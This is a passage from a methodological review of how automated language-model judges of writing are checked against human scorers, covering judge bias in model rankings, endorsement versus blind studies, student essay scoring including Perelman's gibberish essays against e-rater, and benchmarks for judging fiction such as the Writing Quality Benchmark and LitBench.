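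More prompts do not help if the judge's errors have a common cause. Suppose model A writes better answers than model B on every prompt, but B's answers are longer and the judge likes length, so it picks B 52% of the time. Over 101 prompts, B comes out ahead about 66% of the time. Over 2,601 prompts, B comes out ahead about 98% of the time. The average score that a judge gives a model has three parts:

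average score = true quality + bias towards that model + random error

As with the WritingBench averages, adding prompts reduces random error but not bias, because the bias shifts scores in the same direction across prompts. If the bias is equal for all models, as with the judge that marks every essay two points too high, the ranking does not change. The bias reverses the order of two models when the judge favors the weaker one by more than the true gap between them.

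*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how much bias a given rate of agreement allows. For yes/no scores, a judge that agrees with the true verdict on a share r of a model's answers can overrate or underrate that model by as much as 1 − r, if all its errors on that model go in the same direction. It may overrate one model and underrate another, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the models' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

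Researchers can correct the bias by having experts score a small sample of each model's texts. They subtract the judge's average score on that sample from the experts' average, then add the difference to the judge's average over all the other texts. Dorner and colleagues proved that this method can at most halve the number of expert scores needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.

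A judge's accuracy on single texts is a poor guide to how well it ranks models. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 judges score 63 models' answers to 500 prompts, then compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. The best judge reached a τ of 0.83, but the judges that did best on a separate test of single pairs were not always the best at ranking models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) also found that the order of judges changed substantially between the two kinds of test.

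Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement on the same texts (4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models). Nine models form 36 pairs, so each τ value can be converted to the number of pairs that a judge ordered differently from the voters.

| Judge | Kappa on single comparisons | τ for the ranking of models | Model pairs in a different order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
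| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are low partly because each comparison had only one vote, from a site visitor, and partly because the judges could call a tie while the votes in the sample always named a winner. Flash-Lite and Haiku still ranked the models much as the voters did. For 22 of the 23 model pairs that the voters separated clearly, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the voters' favorite reliably. Luna failed on 16 of the 23 pairs, even with the largest samples Han and Kim tried (up to 100 verdicts). The two larger Claude models matched the visitors' preferences less closely than Haiku did, but editors might have agreed with the larger models.

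Three of the judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons in which none of them called a tie. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but Han and Kim point out that a single careless vote would also cause all three to be counted as wrong.

### Single criteria and overall judgments

The result seen with the redrafted library letter can also occur across a whole set of texts. Suppose 100 stories are grouped into 50 pairs and scored on a rubric with ten yes/no criteria, such as "names a setting", "the main character faces a setback" and "the ending makes its meaning clear". A trained reader and the judge give the same verdict in 920 of the 1,000 decisions, so criterion-level agreement is 92%. Editors who have not seen the rubric then choose the better story in each pair. They choose the story with the higher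 rubric score in 25 of the 50 pairs, the rate expected by chance.

In one of these pairs, a man sells his dead brother's boat. One version ends with him carrying the anchor up four flights of stairs to his kitchen. The other adds that he finally understood that grief, too, is an anchor. The judge correctly gives the second version the point for a clear ending, but the editors prefer the first.

The researcher can find the source of the problem by recalculating the totals from the trained reader's verdicts. If those totals also match the editors' choices only half the time, the problem lies in the criteria or their weights, and a more accurate judge would not help. If the reader's totals match the editors' choices on 80% of pairs, the judge's errors are the more likely cause. An 8% error rate over ten criteria averages almost one error per story, which can reverse the order of two stories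 whose totals differ by a point.

The correlation of 0.81 that Rao and Callison-Burch found does not measure overall agreement, because it compares two totals based on the same criteria.

### Blind scoring and endorsement

In a blind study, experts score the texts without seeing the automated judge's scores, and the researcher then compares the two sets of scores. In an endorsement study, experts see the judge's score, often with its reasons, and say whether they agree. Papers may report either result as "agreement with humans", although the two kinds of study measure different things.

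*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behavior in AI systems, shows how to report separate labels. Six people and an automated judge labelled the same 90 items, with two people on each item. The judge matched a person's label 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and two people matched each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), so the judge did nearly as well as a second person.

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used endorsement to validate rubrics for a system that trains models to revise their own writing. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote texts for 100 tasks, half creative writing and half reports. GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the texts against rubrics that Claude-4.5-Sonnet had written. Three human experts reviewed each judge's evaluations and marked an evaluation as "aligned" if they agreed with both the score and the main reasons for it. On average, they marked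 90.3% of evaluations as aligned, with 89.3% for creative writing and 91.3% for reports. Liu and colleagues conclude that the automated scores reliably approximate human judgment.

The experts in the study found most of the evaluations acceptable. This kind of check is useful because an expert who sees the judge's reasons can catch praise for a scene that isn't in the story, or an obvious factual error that the judge missed. Deciding whether an evaluation is acceptable is also quicker than scoring a text blind, which matters when the texts are long reports.

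The endorsement rate, the share of a judge's scores that experts accept when shown them, does not show that the experts would have given similar scores themselves. Suppose experts reading blind would give 5 texts a score of 5 out of 10, 25 texts a 6, 40 texts a 7, 25 texts an 8 and 5 texts a 9, and that they accept any score within a point of their own. A judge that gave all 100 texts a 7 would have an endorsement rate of 90%, but its quadratic weighted kappa would be 0 because it gave the best and worst texts the same score. Seeing the judge's score first may raise the endorsement rate further, because a confident explanation can sway an undecided expert.

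The results suggest that the experts allowed some leeway. On the task-specific criteria, Gemini's scores averaged 0.89 and DeepSeek's 0.81 for the same texts, yet the experts endorsed 89% of Gemini's evaluations and 92% of DeepSeek's, so they probably accepted different scores for some of the same texts. The account of the study gives no blind scores, kappa or rate of agreement among the experts, so the 90.3% cannot be compared with how often the experts agreed with each other. All the texts also came from one model, which may have made them similar in quality. In training, DeepSeek compared each new text with a reference text, but the experts had not checked any such comparisons.

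Liu and colleagues also treat the judges' similar average scores as evidence of reliability. But two judges can have the same average even if they rank the texts in opposite orders. Even judges that agree closely on each text could still disagree with expert readers. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), two models that compared replies for coherence had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but one of them had a kappa of only 0.21 with experts on the same task.

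A researcher can combine the two designs by having experts score each text blind, then showing them the judge's score and reasons and recording which of their own scores they correct. To measure how readily experts accept any score, the researcher can secretly raise or lower some of the judge's scores by two points. If experts endorse the altered scores almost as often as the real ones, a 90% endorsement rate is little evidence that the judge's scores are accurate.

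### Reading a reported agreement figure

- Who read the texts, and did they give their verdicts before seeing the judge's?
- Did they assess single criteria or give an overall judgment? A match between two rubric totals is not a match with an overall judgment.
- Is the figure about single texts or a ranking of models?
- How well would a judge do if it gave every text the same score, or always chose the longer text?
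- How often did the experts agree with one another on the same texts?
- How many of the pairs were close, and what happened to ties?
- If the figure is a correlation, how far apart were the average scores?
- How many texts were there? With 100, an agreement rate of 76% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

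## Checking scores of student essays

Researchers have used automated scoring on student essays longer than on any other writing, and they usually check it against scores from markers trained on a rubric, such as the National Writing Project's scorers. An automated judge that reproduces these scores can do much of a trained marker's job, which is useful to a school that already trusts its rubric. But agreement with these markers is not evidence that the rubric captures what an editor or a writing teacher would value without it.

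How much rubric scores can differ from expert readers' judgments depends on the kind of rubric. Some exams use a single score, based on a description of a typical essay at each level, which is fairly close to an overall judgment. Others add up scores for separate criteria. Of the 65 studies that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, 26 used a single-score rubric and 37 used separate criteria.

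### Feature-based scorers and nonsense essays

Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, from the 1960s, predicted markers' scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Page openly distinguished the quality he cared about, which he called a "trin", from its measurable stand-in, which he called a "prox". For example, good diction is a trin, and the share of an essay's words that are not on a list of common words is a prox for it.

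ETS's scoring program, e-rater, uses more features but combines them in much the same way. It adds up measures of grammar errors, organisation, word length and rarity of vocabulary, each multiplied by a weight. ETS chooses the weights that best reproduce the scores people gave to a large set of essays. Li and colleagues note that such systems agreed well with human markers on the kinds of assignment they were built for, but often did worse on others.

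Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, set out to show that a text could have all the right features but no meaning. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes how he and three undergraduates took four weeks to build a program that generates a gibberish essay from one to three keywords. He submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Sixteen received the top score of 6, including one that contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Length helped, since 14 of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words.

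The test makers confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ran 106,239 BABEL essays through the 2014 version of e-rater, which gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version gave many of them lower scores, but still far higher than they deserved. Cahill and colleagues then built a detector to separate BABEL essays from real ones, and it made no errors on 41,260 test essays. On 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90, according to their results table. Human markers had given 89 of those a 1 or judged them unscorable. In high-stakes exams, ETS also sends an essay to another human rater when e-rater's score is far from the first rater's.

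Perelman replied that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, because students cannot run BABEL during an exam. But students can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and a detector trained on pure gibberish may not detect this. In an earlier experiment, ETS had replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores did not change. Perelman objected that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

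Perelman's best evidence from real candidates is that, on one GRE task, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. ETS's researchers suggested that some candidates might have memorised long, well-written passages at coaching schools. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater gives it credit for grammar and structure. The BABEL essays show that automated and human scores can agree on ordinary essays because of features that have little to do with meaning. They don't show how often this leads to a wrong score for a real student, so Perelman's conclusion that automated scoring "does not work" goes further than his experiment supports.

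### Language models as essay judges

A language model can score an essay without first learning from hundreds of marked ones, and it doesn't rely on a short list of features that a student could memorise. Its agreement with human markers varies widely. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Testing organisations generally regard a kappa above 0.70 as acceptable and one above 0.80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result and others reported dozens. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old.

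Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on three large public collections of essays. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners, scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. DREsS has 8,487 essays, also by English learners, scored on three traits. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, performed best. On ASAP 2.0, it had a kappa of 0.60 and matched the human score exactly on 47% of essays.

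It agreed less with the markers on separate traits, where it was often much stricter than they were. The table shows its results when the prompt gave only the trait names and the scale. Kappa is twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their averages. The last column shows kappa with that difference set to zero. Its values are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures averaged over two parts of each collection.

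| Collection and trait | Kappa | Judge's average minus markers' average | Kappa with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 |
| ELLIPSE: phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| ELLIPSE: grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 |
| DREsS: language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
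| DREsS: organization | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| DREsS: content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.40 |

The judge looks worst on grammar mostly because it is strict. It marked grammar a full point lower than people did, yet it put the essays in a similar order. Kucia and colleagues point out that the prompt did not say the writers were learning English, so the model may have applied a native speaker's standard. A constant gap like this is easy to correct, and on ELLIPSE, five marked essays were usually enough to detect it.

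The results for content and organization in DREsS are more worrying, because the gap is small and the disagreement is mostly about which essays are better. Some of this disagreement may come from the human scores, since DREsS merges several older collections under one rubric. Kucia and colleagues had only one human score per essay, so they could not calculate an agreement ceiling.

Giving the judge the full rubric raised kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 on ASAP 2.0 but lowered average kappa from 0.32 to 0.24 on ELLIPSE. Much of that drop was again due to strictness. For cohesion, kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.41, but with the gap in strictness removed, it was 0.58 under both prompts.

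Kucia and colleagues also checked whether the judge favored long essays. On ASAP 2.0, word count correlated at 0.71 with the human scores and at 0.47 with the judge's scores, which they take as a sign that length influenced the model less than it influenced people. The figures do not support this, because the judge's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with the human scores. If the judge's scores were just the human scores with random errors added, their correlation with length would be about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. On ELLIPSE, the judge's scores correlated more strongly with length than the human scores did (0.33 against 0.18), which random errors cannot explain.

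Other studies report higher agreement, partly because of the essays they used. In *MAGIC*, Jordán, Yin and colleagues (2026) scored 48 sample GRE essays that ETS had published with their scores. One prompt to Google's Gemma 3 27B gave a kappa of 0.61. Agreement rose to 0.77 when five copies of the model each scored one trait and a sixth combined their scores and comments into an overall score. That kappa is higher than Llama's 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, even though the root-mean-square error was larger (1.0 point against roughly 0.9, both on a six-point scale), because ETS's samples cover the whole scale, while most ASAP 2.0 essays have middling scores. The samples are also free online, so the model's training data may have included the essays and their scores.

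The kappa for one set of essays is therefore a poor guide to the kappa for another. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models scored Estonian national exams about as accurately and consistently as human raters, and often reached the limit set by the raters' own disagreement. But *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments is specific to model, prompt and institution* (2026) cautions against applying such results elsewhere, as its title indicates, and cites earlier work in which automated marks were too lenient for weak psychology essays and too harsh for strong ones.

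Agreement can also vary by criterion. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, the study of graduate students' English, the models' scores for the use of connectors consistently differed from the human scores by more than a point. The models' scores also agreed more with one another than with the human scores in nearly every comparison.

### A check against two writing tutors

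Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) hired two English tutors to check the automated judge in *iRULER*, a tool that scores a draft against a rubric, explains the scores and suggests revisions. In their main experiment, 48 people each revised four short argumentative essays, two alone and two with automated feedback, and the judge scored the revised essays. The tutors, who came from a university language centre and had five and eight years' experience, scored a random half of the 192 revised essays. Each tutor scored 60 essays, including 24 that both scored. They did not know what kind of feedback the writers had received.

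| Criterion | Agreement between the tutors (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement between judge and tutors (quadratic weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Organization | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Language use | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Total score | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The tutors' figures are uncertain because they come from only 24 shared essays (the 95% interval for content runs from 0.55 to 0.95), but they suggest that the judge had room to improve on content and organization.

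The judge matched the tutors better on the total than on any single criterion. This can happen because errors on different criteria partly cancel out, as when a judge scores content too high and vocabulary too low. The choice of essays probably helped as well. The originals were all of similar, middling quality, but the automated scores of essays revised with feedback rose by 16 to 31 points out of 100 on average. If the tutors also saw large gains, a judge could match their totals fairly well just by giving higher scores to the essays that had improved a lot.

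The tutors used the same rubric as the judge, so the 0.88 measures agreement between two rubric totals. A version of the judge without the rubric reached 0.76. The lower figure is unsurprising, because the tutors' totals came from the rubric. Bai and colleagues could have tested whether the judge's scores match the tutors' overall judgment by asking the tutors to rank some essays before showing them the criteria.

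### How a rubric put model essays ahead

The Korean study *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* shows how a rubric total can favor one group of writers. Three student readers first guessed which of 30 argumentative essays came from language models. They then learned the answers, discussed what they had noticed, and helped adapt a national framework for assessing argumentative writing into a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. They used it to score 30 new essays, six by school students and six by each of four models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1). The essays were divided equally among elementary, middle and high school levels, and the models were instructed to write at the given level.

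The models' essays averaged 71.79 points, 18.35 more than the students' average of 53.44. All three readers gave every model a higher average total than they gave the students.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard language | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
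| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 | +2.15 |
| Enough evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Depth of evidence | 5 | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
| Counterargument | 5 | 1.56 | 2.96 | +1.40 |
| Relevant evidence | 5 | 3.44 | 4.83 | +1.39 |
| Keeping to the topic | 5 | 3.67 | 4.97 | +1.31 |
| Consistent position | 5 | 3.56 | 4.72 | +1.17 |
| Links between sentences | 5 | 3.33 | 4.50 | +1.17 |
| Accurate word choice | 5 | 4.67 | 4.97 | +0.31 |
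| No needless repetition | 5 | 4.22 | 4.17 | −0.06 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Total | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

Spelling and register are worth only 15 of the 100 points but account for 8.19 points of the gap, or 44.7%. The models' essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings (24 essays, three readers) and for register in 70. To get all ten points for spelling, an essay needed errors in fewer than 1% of its words, which is much harder for a child than for a language model.

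The models' lead on spelling is large because spelling is worth ten points. They earned 100% of those points and the students 53%, a difference of 4.72 points. This nearly cancels the students' combined lead of 4.99 on creative content, creative wording and natural phrasing. If spelling were worth five points, the models' lead on it would be 2.36. The readers' rubric gives half of all points to expression, the section that contains spelling and register, while the national framework gives expression 10 points out of 45.

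The weights did not create the models' lead, which grew to 21.0 points when the researchers gave all 16 criteria equal weight, partly because creative content and creative wording then counted for less. The models also scored higher on every criterion for evidence and argument. For the students to match the models, the three criteria on which they did best would have to carry about 61% of the points instead of 25%, and few teachers would design a rubric for argumentative essays that way.

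Those three criteria are also the ones the readers hardly agreed on. The study measures agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when readers give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are almost unrelated. For a single reader, it was 0.61 on the total, but 0.19 on creative content, 0.16 on creative wording and 0.09 on natural phrasing. One reader found every model's phrasing more natural than the students', while another found the reverse and gave GPT-4o's essays an average of zero. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, even a perfect judge's scores could correlate at most about 0.3 with one reader's scores for natural phrasing, but 0.78 with that reader's totals. A researcher who validated a judge on the total alone could report good agreement without learning how it scores creativity.

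The readers may have scored essays differently when they suspected that AI had written them. They had built the rubric after learning which earlier essays were AI-written, and they recorded a guess about the source of each new essay as they scored it. They never judged the essays overall without the rubric, so the study cannot show whether they would have preferred the models' essays.

The gap was also smaller for older students, at 24.75 points for elementary school, 21.67 for middle school and 8.63 for high school, though each figure rests on only two student essays. The readers used the same rubric at all three levels. It had no criterion for writing at the assigned level, so a model told to write like a young child lost no points for producing polished adult prose.

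## Checking scores of fiction and literary prose

Magazines and publishers don't mark stories against a rubric, so fiction, unlike student essays, has no existing set of scores from trained markers. Researchers who test automated judges on stories must either write criteria and pay experts to apply them or find out which of two texts readers prefer. The first large test used criteria. Most later ones use choices between two texts, although in some pairs the preferred text wasn't chosen by a reader.

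### The Torrance-based tests

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking into a checklist for short stories. The original tests measure fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration in how people come up with ideas, for instance by having them think of unusual uses for an object. Eight people who write or teach fiction proposed 126 measures under these four headings, and the researchers grouped these into 14 yes/no tests. A story passes one test if its ending feels "natural and earned", and another if it has a subtext as well as a surface meaning. Its total score is the number of tests it passes.

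Ten other experts, who were university teachers of creative writing, literary agents and graduates of writing programmes, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, a magazine known for its fiction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of the originals' plots. The researchers made the models expand their drafts to within 200 words of the originals so that length would not sway the experts. Three experts read each story without knowing its source, and each judged it on all 14 tests, for a total of 2,016 verdicts. The New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%.

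The experts' kappa averaged 0.41 on single tests, and their totals correlated at 0.69. Both figures owe a great deal to the gap between the magazine's stories and the models'. Suppose the experts agreed on nothing except that gap, so that each expert passed any New Yorker story with one fixed probability, any GPT-4 story with another, and so on. Their kappa would then be:

κ = Var(p) / (p̄ × (1 − p̄))

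Here p is the pass rate for each of the four sources, and p̄ is their average. On the coherence test the pass rates were 22.2%, 33.3%, 55.6% and 91.7%, so the formula gives 0.070/0.250, or 0.28. The experts' kappa on that test was 0.27. The table makes the same comparison for five of the tests and for the average of all 14.

| Test | New Yorker stories that passed | Models' stories that passed | Experts' kappa | Kappa if only the source mattered | GPT-4's kappa with the experts |
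|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent whole | 91.7% | 37.0% | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Developed characters | 61.1% | 13.9% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Free of clichés | 91.7% | 22.2% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Original idea | 75.0% | 10.2% | 0.66 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| Subtext | 88.9% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 14 | 84.7% | 22.2% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

On most tests, the experts agreed about individual stories hardly more than the gap between sources would produce. The test for an original idea is the clearest exception. The gap between sources could also explain the correlation of 0.69 between the experts' totals. They would have correlated just as strongly if they had varied independently around the average for each source, with a standard deviation of 2.7 tests. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how well experts would agree on a dozen stories of similar quality, such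 as drafts from several current models.

The gap between sources should also have made it easy for an automated judge to agree with the experts. A program that passed every New Yorker story and failed every other story, without reading any of them, would have had a kappa of roughly 0.7 with the experts' majority verdicts. The three language models answered the same 14 questions, one at a time, and their average kappas were 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude. GPT-4's highest kappa was 0.31, on the question about clichés. On five questions its kappa was zero, which is what a judge gets by giving every story the same verdict.

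The prompts may have contributed to this. For the test of sensory detail, the judge had to list everything in the story that appeals to each of the five senses before answering yes or no. Almost any story, even one full of stock descriptions, yields such a list, and writing it may make the judge more likely to answer yes. The experts received the same explanation of the test but were not told to make a list.

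The experts in this study also ranked the four stories in each group after scoring them, which gives some evidence on whether a rubric total matches an overall judgment. They put the New Yorker story first 89% of the time. Claude's stories came second almost twice as often as GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5's usually came last, so the ranking followed the order of the pass rates. But the experts had just answered 14 questions about each story, and those questions may have shaped their preferences. They also attributed more than 80% of the stories by the two GPT models to AI. A rubric that works well on such different stories could still fail to distinguish between two good ones.

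Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their tests reflect the taste of a small group trained in "highbrow" literary fiction. One test asks for diverse perspectives, which could count against a story with a single narrator, and another asks for an original form, which only 63.9% of the New Yorker stories had. A traditional story in one voice could therefore lose two of the 14 points without being any worse. All three judges are also long out of date, so their near-zero kappas are now mainly of historical interest.

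### The Writing Quality Benchmark

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), three members of the same team, later replaced the tests with a single question. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, they combined five collections of texts into the Writing Quality Benchmark. The judge gets a writing instruction and two texts, and picks the one with the higher writing quality. The benchmark contains 3,344 different pairs and 1,385 repeats with the two texts in the opposite order, for a total of 4,729.

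The table shows the accuracy of two untrained judges (OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3), Pangram (a commercial detector of AI text), and the researchers' own reward model. A reward model is trained on human preferences or edits to score text.

| Texts compared | Different pairs | Source of the preference | GPT-4o | o3 | AI-text detector | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published author or AI version | 560 | Assumed | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
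| Stories from the 2023 study | 72 | Three experts | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| AI paragraphs before and after editing | 603 | Three professional writers | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Published author or student's imitation | 150 | Assumed | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| Two AI answers on Chatbot Arena | 1,959 | Site visitors | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | 3,344 | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

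Experts compared the two texts in only 675 of the 3,344 pairs, and visitors to Chatbot Arena compared them in another 1,959. The labels for the remaining 710 rest on the assumption that the published author's text is better than the AI version or the student's imitation. This is reasonable for writers such as Alice Munro, but it will sometimes be wrong. The experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment sometimes preferred a prompted AI passage to a trained writer's. A score of 100% on these pairs therefore doesn't show how often a judge agrees with readers. A judge might also recognise a published passage from its training data.

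The reward model is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. Its training data came from 1,000 paragraphs that language models wrote and expert writers edited, with a quality score from 1 to 10 for each version. It learned to pick the edited version and to predict the scores. It uses no rubric and outputs a score without an explanation. The researchers later used it to choose among drafts, which tests the writing as well as the score.

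The reward model's lead of 10 points over o3 depends heavily on one collection, which compares published authors' writing with AI versions. The human text is always the "better" one there, so the detector gets every comparison right without measuring quality. Without that collection, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 63.5%, a lead of about 4 points. The edited paragraphs also favor the reward model, because they come from the same corpus as its training data. When both are excluded, o3 leads by 70.8% to 66.3%.

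The reward model has still learned more than how to detect AI text. It beats the detector by 16 points on the edited paragraphs. When a published author is paired with a student, both texts are human-written and the detector does no better than chance, but the reward model picks the published author 67.3% of the time. However, o3 does equally well on those pairs without special training.

o3's 41.4% accuracy on the edited paragraphs needs the most explaining. Each group has three versions of a short passage: a model's draft, a model-edited version and a professionally edited version. Hard pairs would pull a judge's accuracy towards 50%, but only a preference opposed to the writers' could pull it clearly below that. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 all scored between 37% and 40% on the same paragraphs, so o3 isn't the only model with this tendency.

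The edits suggest that the judges may treat figurative language as a sign of skill. In one pair, the version that scored worse describes a mother's recovery from grief as "a delicate bloom unfurling in the wake of a harsh winter", while the preferred version says that she "slowly emerged from her all-consuming grief". A judge that rewards figurative language would choose the first version. Chakrabarty and colleagues also give an example in which a language model chose an AI passage over one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model's explanation praised the AI passage for its emotional depth and called Ernaux's descriptions literal. Ernaux is known for plain prose, so the model marked her down for a deliberate stylistic choice.

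The same model, o3, reached 85.4% on the stories from the 2023 study. Half of those pairs compared a New Yorker story with one by a 2023 model, and the models' stories had faults that don't depend on taste. The experts complained of characters who vanished, contradictory events and endings that dragged on. A strong model can detect such faults even if it favors ornate prose. The events in the edited paragraphs are largely the same in every version, so the judge has to choose mostly on style. The 85.4% is also uncertain, because it rests on 12 groups of four stories and o3 may have been trained on the New Yorker stories.

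The labels for a further experiment depended even less on readers' judgements. Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained the reward model after adding 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that writing students had published in literary magazines, all scored 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Students who imitated those authors from a detailed outline got 8.6, and the best language models got about 7 from the same outline. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence of generalisation, since most of the authors it scored were not in the training data. But the added scores were based on who wrote each paragraph, so the model may have learned to recognise a kind of published literary prose and give it high scores.

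### Reddit votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used the votes of a much larger audience in *LitBench*. They collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, and the story with more votes in each pair counts as the better one.

Raw votes would be a poor guide, so the researchers filtered the story pairs. They required every story to have at least ten votes and left out pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. The winner had to be the later story, so that it could not have won by being visible for longer. At first the longer story won in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

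Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best untrained judge, with an accuracy of 73%. Several others were close, including DeepSeek-R1 at 71% and GPT-4.1 at 70%, while small open-weight models scored between 58% and 66%. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models on 43,827 older pairs, and the best reached 78%. One of them used the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each story a score r and calculates the probability that readers prefer story A to story B:

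P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two stories have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring story's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to give the stories that won a higher probability of winning. As with the model trained on expert edits, nobody specifies any criteria.

Every LitBench judge chose between two stories, so none of these figures measures a rubric score. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts for the untrained judges and used the one that worked best for each family of models. Some prompts list qualities to consider, such as imagery, tension and insight, while others ask which story would get more votes on Reddit. A judge asked about Reddit votes is predicting popularity, and it might predict correctly even if it would have picked the other story on merit.

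Popularity on the forum also reflects its users' tastes. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while the losers tended to be dry or confusing. An editor might value the winners' qualities in a comic short story but care much less about them in a literary novel.

A follow-up with new texts gave weaker results. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o together wrote 64 stories for each of 40 of the prompts, and the Bradley–Terry reward model ranked them. Then 46 crowd workers compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories for each prompt. They preferred the top-ranked story only 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Part of the drop from 78% is probably due to noise in single votes, since lay readers often disagree. Another possible reason is that the reward model learned from stories by people, which may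 differ from one another in different ways than stories by the same two AI models do.

### Trained evaluators

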